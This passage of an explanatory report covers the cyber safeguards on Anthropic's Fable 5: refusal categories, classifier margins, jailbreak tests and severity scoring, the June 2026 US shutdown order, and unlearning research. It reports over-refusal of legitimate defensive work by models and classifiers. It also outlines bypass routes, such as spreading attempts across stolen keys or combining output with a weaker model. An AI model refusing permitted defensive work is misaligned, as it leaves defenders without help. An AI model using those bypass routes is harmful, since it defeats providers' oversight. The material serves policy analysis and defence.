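When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's refusals does not disable the other safeguards, SecurityWeek reports. Anthropic also said that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. However, the safeguards are probably not fully independent, because a request that closely resembles ordinary programming may get past the model, the probe and the classifier.

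### Four categories of request

After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in June, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should and should not block. The list divides cyber work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing or debugging malware; getting past antivirus software; sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
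| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; attacking a client's network to test it; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
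| Benign use | Reverse engineering malware; analysing logs; fixing known vulnerabilities | Allow |

The table lists writing or improving malware at one end, as prohibited, and reverse engineering it (working out what a finished program does) at the other, as benign. An antivirus analyst and a criminal might give the model the same file, but their requests usually differ because the analyst wants an explanation and the criminal wants a program that works better.

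A request for help breaking into a network reveals much less about the person's intent, so Fable 5 blocks such requests for everyone, and security testers have to apply for vetted access to another model. Even some prohibited work has honest uses. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, for example, but Anthropic forbids it because it could cause harm and because real attackers do it so often.

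The line between the two dual-use categories depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Finding a vulnerability is high-risk if no widely available model could find it and low-risk if many could. As public models improve, more of this work becomes low-risk even if Fable 5 does not change. The rule makes sense as policy, but it must be hard to apply in real time, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

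Anthropic later adopted a simpler rule. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, says that any user may look for vulnerabilities in source code, while the classifiers still block searches in compiled programs. Defenders generally have the source code of their own software, and attackers often do not. A classifier can also tell source code from compiled programs much more easily than it can estimate difficulty. But the rule allows an intruder to search stolen source code, and it stops a hospital from examining a commercial program that it runs but did not write.

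*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more explicit way to decide which requests to refuse. It rates each request on five properties: how much it would contribute to an attack, how serious that attack could be, how much it would help defence, how often legitimate users would need it, and how technically complex it is. Anthropic's categories reflect similar judgements about harm and benefit, but the framework also rates the frequency of legitimate use separately, which matters a great deal when a classifier handles millions of requests.

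### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block, much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous model. The margin covers many low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. The underlying model was better at hacking, so a harmful request that the classifiers missed could do more damage. The company accepted that the extra blocks would frustrate users so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks. A prompt that gets only slightly past the boundary unblocks a request within the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous, and more harmful requests remain blocked.

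An example with invented numbers shows how a margin leads to harmless requests being blocked. Suppose users send 1,000,000 cyber requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the others.

| Invented example | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 990 | 49,950 | 50,940 |
| Allowed | 10 | 949,050 | 949,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

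The classifier performs well by the usual measures, but only about 2% of the requests it blocks are malicious. Harmless requests outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1, so even if the classifier wrongly blocks only a small share of them, they far outnumber the malicious requests it blocks.

A single block is therefore weak evidence of a user's intent. In this example, a provider that closed an account after one block would be wrong about 98% of the time. It needs other evidence before closing an account, such as repeated blocks or a pattern across many conversations.

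Wrongful blocks disrupt long tasks more than single questions. If a defender's agent makes 50 requests, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrongly blocked, it has only about an 8% chance of finishing without a block. In practice, errors would be correlated, because a task that looks suspicious at one step tends to look suspicious at the next. A defender with such a task might therefore be blocked far more often than average, while someone who asks only about firewall settings might never be blocked.

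Widening the margin further brings diminishing returns. If a wider margin raised the share of malicious requests caught from 99% to 99.5%, but also raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 5% to 10%, it would stop five more malicious requests and 49,950 more harmless ones. That could still be worthwhile if one of the five would have led to an attack that shut down a hospital, and if the people behind the harmless requests could get help elsewhere. Rerouting to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm from each wrongly blocked request, as does a verified-access programme that approves applicants quickly.

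### Legitimate work that models refuse

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users, most of whom presumably never asked about security, and includes the classifiers for biology and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. It also counts correct and mistaken blocks together, so it can't be compared with the error rate in the example above. Security professionals could still be wrongly blocked at a very high rate even though the overall figure is low.

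Some security researchers complained immediately. SC World quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to cyber, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche said that asking the model to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic itself lists secure coding and news about cyber activity as benign, so these were errors by its own standards. However, these are individual reports from the first days after release and don't show how common such errors were.

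More systematic evidence comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this American contest, student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers who have permission to break in. The study found that models with safety training systematically refused legitimate requests when these contained words associated with attacks. Defenders can hardly avoid such words when describing what an attacker is doing. The study also points out that an agent cannot stop halfway through a task to explain itself or ask a person for guidance. The study predates Fable 5 and concerns refusals by models generally, but a classifier trained on similar vocabulary could easily make the same mistake.

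In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the trade-off. He argued that most users could never have had Mythos 5, so they should compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which they could still use. Someone whom the safeguards send back to Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases is still better off than someone who has to use it all the time. This argument is convincing for an ordinary programmer but offers little to a malware analyst, whose whole job may consist of blocked requests and who gains nothing from Fable 5 if the system keeps sending that work to Opus 4.8.

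The number of wrong blocks has since risen and fallen. After Amazon reported a bypass, Anthropic added a classifier in late June that flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 then blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 had, according to its system card, though still more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with a narrower margin. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considered as strong as before.

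If that is right, many of the earlier blocks added no safety. A better classifier can distinguish more harmless requests from malicious ones, so a developer can sometimes reduce wrong blocks without giving up security. Even so, if a 55% reduction in blocks in the invented example came entirely from harmless requests, the classifier would still block about 22 of them for every malicious one.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

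Researchers and hobbyists regularly announce that they have jailbroken a new model. The model may have explained something found in any textbook, or it may now help with almost any attack. Security specialists already have a common scale for rating software vulnerabilities, but the AI industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. As a result, developers could not easily decide which reports to deal with first, and governments had no standard for when to intervene.

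Anthropic therefore drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
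- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique unblocks. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to develop and that they kept confidential gets zero.

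The total of the four scores determines the initial level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not quickly fix the weakness. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

The draft illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's first scenario, someone jailbreaks a model at that time and gets it to find the flaw, which by assumption no other tool or model could do. The jailbreak counts as relatively severe because it gives the attacker something new and dangerous. In the second scenario, someone does the same with a present-day model. The output is essentially the same, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain and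 the severity level are both zero.

This is a sensible way for a developer to set priorities. Fixing a jailbreak does not protect anyone if attackers can get the same result from a free scanner, and the fix might block more honest users. But a jailbreak with a low score could still lead to a harmful attack, because some organisations may still run software with an old vulnerability. A successful attack would harm them as much as it would have in 2021.

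Because the baseline moves, one company's scores also depend on what other companies release. If a competitor released a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would become less severe on this scale, because attackers would have an alternative. Each developer could then truthfully report that jailbreaks of its own models added little to what attackers could already do, even as public tools became more dangerous. A government that used the scale would have to track the baseline as well as the scores.

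The scoring may also underrate jailbreaks that help novices. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain only if it produces expert-level output or greatly benefits experts. This emphasis is reasonable because expert attackers can do the most damage individually, but a jailbreak that let thousands of unskilled people run old attacks might cause more harm in total. Its breadth and ease of weaponisation would raise its overall score somewhat, provided its capability gain was above zero.

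### Making jailbreaks narrow and costly

Anthropic believes it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Its stated goal for Fable 5 was to make the remaining universal jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale. It expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

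Tests before the release broadly supported this. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past a similar set of safeguards on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic estimates at roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a specific task. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. An outside company tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests for harmful cyber help, and Fable 5 complied with none.

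Anthropic acknowledges that the competitions were easier to defend against than a real attack. Participants could not automate their attempts through the normal programming interface, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The automated attacker that completed 5% of tasks on Fable 5 could return to an earlier point. Anthropic thought that this 5% did not indicate a serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

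AISI's experts made more progress. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. AISI warned against comparing these times with its tests of other models, because it had to adapt its methods and was still working when Fable 5 came out. The results suggest that the safeguards were much better at preventing long attacks than at blocking individual answers.

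Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, considered the restriction a failure, writing that it "was bypassed within days". Anthropic's view was that, by the end of June, every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had been minor and nobody had found a universal one. The two positions partly reflect different standards. If the safeguards were meant to stop Fable 5 from ever helping with an attack, one successful jailbreak shows that they failed. If they were meant to limit how much help an attacker can get, their success depends on what the jailbreak unblocked and whether the attacker could have got it elsewhere.

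A narrow jailbreak limits an attacker who needs many kinds of help. Someone who wants to enter a network, move through it and steal data may have to find a new way past the safeguards at each stage, and every failed attempt adds to the record that Anthropic can examine. The limit matters less to an attacker who needs only one thing, such as an exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular browser. That could be enough for a spying campaign, because the attacker could do the rest with other tools. Anthropic's draft scale allows for this by letting assessors raise the level when a narrow technique produces an especially dangerous result.

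High costs also do little to deter a state or a successful ransomware group. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, tested the final version of the safeguards on Opus 4.8. It adapted an earlier jailbreak to them in about five days and then exploited a Firefox vulnerability.

Only the first user has to do all the work of finding a jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, others can copy it until the developer blocks it. Anthropic can make the repair in one place because Fable 5 is a closed model. It pays outside researchers to look for jailbreaks, accepts reports through the security platform HackerOne, and was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These measures work when the discoverer reports or publishes the technique. A careful criminal would do neither, so Anthropic would have to notice the misuse in its own records.

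Repeated attempts can also get past a classifier that is nearly always right. In the invented example, a malicious request has a 1% chance of getting through. If each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success, and an automated attacker can make that many quickly. The 99 or so blocks would form a conspicuous pattern in one account, which is why blocking should be combined with later analysis, but an attacker with many stolen keys could spread the attempts across accounts.

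The September test of Fable 5.1 suggests another limit, which is that attackers can combine a safeguarded model's output with another model's work. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and never obtained a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, it produced a working exploit by combining output from Fable 5.1 with the work of a second, less capable model. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 answered only requests that its policy allows, and the other model supplied the critical steps.

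No classifier that judges only the input to Fable 5.1 could reliably prevent this without blocking a lot of ordinary programming. Anthropic argues that weaker models could probably have produced comparable results by themselves, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. That is plausible for well-known vulnerabilities such as Log4Shell, one of the four. The argument would be less reassuring for a flaw that only a model as strong as Fable 5.1 could exploit, and the September test included no such flaw.

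## The US order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Until the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had decided for themselves who could use their models.

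### From voluntary review to shutdown

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had taken a much gentler approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily show the government their most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models had enough cyber skill to qualify. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing for the release of new models.

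Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

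On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

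Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need such checks. With them, Anthropic could have kept the models running for Americans. But a foreign attacker could have passed the checks by using an American customer's stolen key, so they would have blocked honest foreign users more reliably than attackers.

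The promise not to require licences applied only to the executive order's own framework, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using older laws. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the shutdown still went against the administration's stated approach.

### Why access can count as an export

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses, under a 2018 law. The rules also cover some transfers that never cross a border. If an engineer in California gives controlled technical plans to a colleague from another country, the law can treat this as an export to that country, called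 a "deemed export". US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign under this rule.

The bureau usually publishes a new rule and invites comments before it takes effect. It can also tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence. Officials had used these "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before Anthropic received one on 12 June. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called Anthropic's letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

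The letter relied on two legal powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a poor fit for an order that also covered civilians from countries such as Canada and Britain, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

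It is also doubtful that using Fable 5 is an export. A user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay on the servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the supplier did not hand over the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. Many of its supporters presumably thought the government did not yet have that power.

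The government could reply that remote users can extract some of the technology through distillation, which involves asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Specialists can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude compiled programs.

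Rozenshtein suggests that a single answer might instead count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This argument is closer to the government's concern, but it would justify controlling dangerous answers rather than every conversation. To defend a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers.

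Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court on 23 June to strike down the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### The dispute over Amazon's report

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic accepted that this was a bypass but called it minor, saying it had unblocked only routine defensive work within the safety margin. It then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test.

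White House adviser David Sacks gave a very different account. He claimed that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

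The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release to the public. As the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues, if people can easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the public model could pose the risk that kept Mythos 5 restricted.

But Amazon's bypass seems to have been limited, like the one AISI's testers had found before the release. Officials had known about the report for less than a day and could not rule out that someone would develop the bypass into something worse. However, the same is true of any new jailbreak, and Anthropic warned that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases.

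Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. Moussouris had given technical advice on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which dozens of countries coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use technology. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Moussouris argues that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing AI can do for defenders, and that a model which helps with this has not lost its safeguards.

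In an open letter dated 14 June, more than 100 security executives and researchers asked the government to lift the order. SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, led the group. The signatories wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". They also complained that the government "has taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

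The two claims are in tension. If other models were nearly as good, the order did little to stop attackers, but defenders could also switch to those models without losing much. Defenders probably lost very little security help when Fable 5 went offline, because most of their cyber requests already went to Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect. Losing Mythos 5 was more serious, because Anthropic had given it to selected defenders specifically for work that Fable 5 refused.

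Some critics also questioned the government's motives. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, after the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk for refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right about the company. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export limits on AI may be necessary, asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind this one. An administration official told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic's models because no others passed the bar Mythos had set. The department published no criteria, so outsiders could not check where that bar was or whether officials had applied it fairly.

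### Bringing the models back

The department relaxed the order on 26 June. A second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. More than 100 companies and institutions were approved, all American, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). About 200 firms had access to Mythos before the shutdown, according to The Next Web (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 remained unavailable until Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July.

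By then Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would handle a new one. Since weaker public models could already do what the technique unblocked, the classifier probably added little security, and it caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

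The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had shut down a model whose protections its own specialists rated highly. Outsiders had only Anthropic's word for this, and the Center for AI Safety cites reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

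Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- **Testing before release:** officials get earlier access to models that significantly advance skills relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- **Sharing information:** Anthropic reports significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, sends officials its threat reports before publication, and joins the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
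- **Joint research:** Anthropic provides dedicated teams and computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard:** Anthropic works with the government and other developers on voluntary security and evaluation rules for the whole industry.

Early access could reduce the chance of another sudden shutdown, because officials would see a model's weaknesses before hundreds of millions of people were using it. Much of this resembles the voluntary framework in the June executive order. But a company whose best models have just been switched off is not entirely free to decline, and other developers had seen this happen. On the day of the partial approval, OpenAI limited the release of its new models at the government's request, starting with partners whose names it had shared with officials. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".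 An administration official came close to confirming this, saying that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, as long as the law set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Warner and Rozenshtein also want Congress to write such a law. The law would need to let the government act quickly in an emergency, when a model might be helping attackers and its developer might refuse to act. The June order showed that the government could act that quickly, but the evidence behind it did not show such an emergency.

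### What the order could not reach

The government got both models withdrawn within five hours of its letter because one American company controlled access to them. It could not have withdrawn an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7 this way, so foreign attackers still had a model that could do everything Amazon's report had demonstrated. They could also have used GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict.

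Anthropic detected no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, so there is little sign that the order took a tool away from any attacker. The shutdown might still have prevented misuse that would have begun in late June, but nobody can measure that.

The United States has had trouble controlling the spread of software before. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The methods spread through academic papers and open-source programs anyway, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI models either, but that the United States could regulate AI at home without stifling competition.

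The order may have helped the makers of open-weight models. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that it drove European and Asian customers towards less erratic suppliers, and that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. The second claim goes too far, because a government can forbid companies under its jurisdiction to host or use a model. In July, the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese models. Such a ban would stop law-abiding companies but not criminals who have their own copies.

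### Allies without access

The order made no exception for allies. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

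In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey in Britain examine the problem for US allies. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. The June order showed that an American official can end that access without notice. Customers usually have no claim under their contracts, because the supplier is obeying the law. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, so using a different platform would not have helped.

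Attackers do not face the same interruption, because they can use open-weight models or sign up for ordinary accounts under false pretences. A country could lose access to the strongest models for defence while its enemies attacked it with models nearly as good. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this mainly as a future danger, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings that defenders can fix without a frontier model.

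In June the harm to allied cyber defence probably fell on a fairly small group, the foreign members of Project Glasswing, who lost access to Mythos 5. They included operators of power, water and hospital systems. The British complaints concerned Fable 5, which people used mostly for other kinds of work. The foreign Glasswing members also waited longer than their American counterparts. On 30 June, four days after the first American organisations had received approval, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners. Glasswing members often examine software that is used worldwide, so a delay for one member could also leave computers in other countries exposed for longer.

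An ally could try to build its own frontier model, but few could afford it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a projection that a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Running existing open-weight models on domestic computers is far cheaper, at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Such models can sort alerts, review code and prioritise patches, but they would trail the best closed models, so Woodward and Rogoyski call this capability "a floor, not parity". They also advise countries to keep their own copies of the weights, in case a government restricts the websites that distribute them.

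The paper compares the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington. Governments could limit similar duplication in AI by negotiating guaranteed access, which the paper also recommends. Allies would still have to trust a future administration to honour the guarantee, which the order of 12 June has made harder.

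### The European Commission's power

The European Union can also take models off the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against providers of the most advanced models. Under *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this power is worded as a "request", the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

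| | US order of June 2026 | EU power under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Reason for acting | Threat to national security | Breach of the law or a serious risk across the EU |
| Who loses access | Foreign nationals everywhere | Customers in the EU |
| Expected first step | A private letter with immediate effect | Technical talks with the provider |

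The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to start with talks. It may use its stronger powers when talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If a provider offers to reduce a risk during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Anthropic and the US government reached a similar compromise in June, but only after the models had gone offline. The dialogue is optional, so in principle the Commission could also act quickly.

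A published law gives companies a better idea of what to expect than a private letter does. But the Commission would have no more control than Washington over open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The AI Act also doesn't solve the allies' problem, because the Commission can use it to remove a model from the European market but not to force an American company to supply one that Washington has told it to withhold.

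## Attempts to leave attack skills out of the model

Classifiers, account checks and government orders all depend on someone still controlling access to the model. A model without attack skills would not need that control, because an attacker who downloaded it, stole its weights or got past its refusals would still have to teach it those skills. The two main methods researchers have tried are filtering the training data so that the model never learns about attacks, and unlearning, which trains a finished model further to degrade its knowledge of them.

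### How filtering and unlearning work

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To filter that collection, a developer chooses a subject to exclude and gathers sample documents about it. A simple program then searches every document for terms typical of the subject. Documents with several of these terms go to a classifier, which separates those about the subject from those that only share some of its vocabulary. The developer discards the documents about the subject and trains the model on everything else. If the filter misses something important, the developer may have to repeat the training, which is very expensive for a large model.

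Unlearning is much cheaper because it starts from a finished model. The developer assembles a "forget" set of texts about the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of ordinary texts, then trains the model to minimise a combined score:

*L* = *L*(forget) + α × *L*(retain)

The first term is high while the model still handles the forget texts as it did before, and the second rises if its handling of ordinary texts changes. α sets the balance between them. If α is too low, the model loses general ability, and if it is too high, the model keeps the unwanted knowledge.

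### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a common test for unlearning. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The 2,225 cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of its computers. They test knowledge related to serious attacks but leave out the most sensitive details, so that publishing them would not help attackers much.

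The same researchers developed an unlearning method called CUT. They recorded a model's internal activity after telling it that it was a novice at a subject such as malware analysis, and again after telling it that it was an expert. The difference between the two recordings gave a direction that represented ignorance of the subject. They then trained the model to shift its activity in that direction when it read text about hacking, while keeping its activity on Wikipedia articles the same.

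They tested CUT on two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cyber questions | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
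| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

After CUT was applied, Zephyr-7B did no better than guessing on the cyber questions and lost only 1.5 points of general knowledge. Of three older methods, the most effective at lowering the cyber score reduced it only to 34.0%, and general knowledge fell to 41.5%. But CUT also badly damaged closely related knowledge. Yi-34B lost almost half its score on ordinary computer security questions, which cover the kind of knowledge defenders need.

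The unlearning withstood some attempts to reverse it. On the one forbidden cyber question tested, an automated attack got the original Yi-34B to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, when Li and colleagues applied CUT to a related model, Mistral-7B, and then trained it on cybersecurity text, its performance on the cyber questions recovered. They had designed the method for closed models, whose developers can control retraining. They also suggested giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users. Anthropic later separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in a similar way, but used classifiers instead of unlearning.

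*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that unlearning methods also struggle to keep knowledge hidden when people ask simple questions in different formats. An underlying difficulty, according to Shankar's survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), is that a model's knowledge of a subject is spread across its parameters and entangled with other knowledge. Developers therefore cannot simply find and delete the part that stores hacking knowledge.

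Newer unlearning methods seem to be more precise. *AGT^AO* (2026) compares several old and new methods on the WMDP cyber questions. After one older method, a model declined to answer a question and then gave the answer in brackets. Another method cut the model's computer science score from 50 to 15, while the paper's own method left it at 51. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) also reports much worse answers to offensive questions with little effect on general computing knowledge. These results weaken the objection that unlearning must ruin a model's knowledge of related subjects. However, the tests measure what a model can answer, and a model that fails them might still be able to break into a network by trial and error.

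### Filtering biology in "Deep Ignorance"

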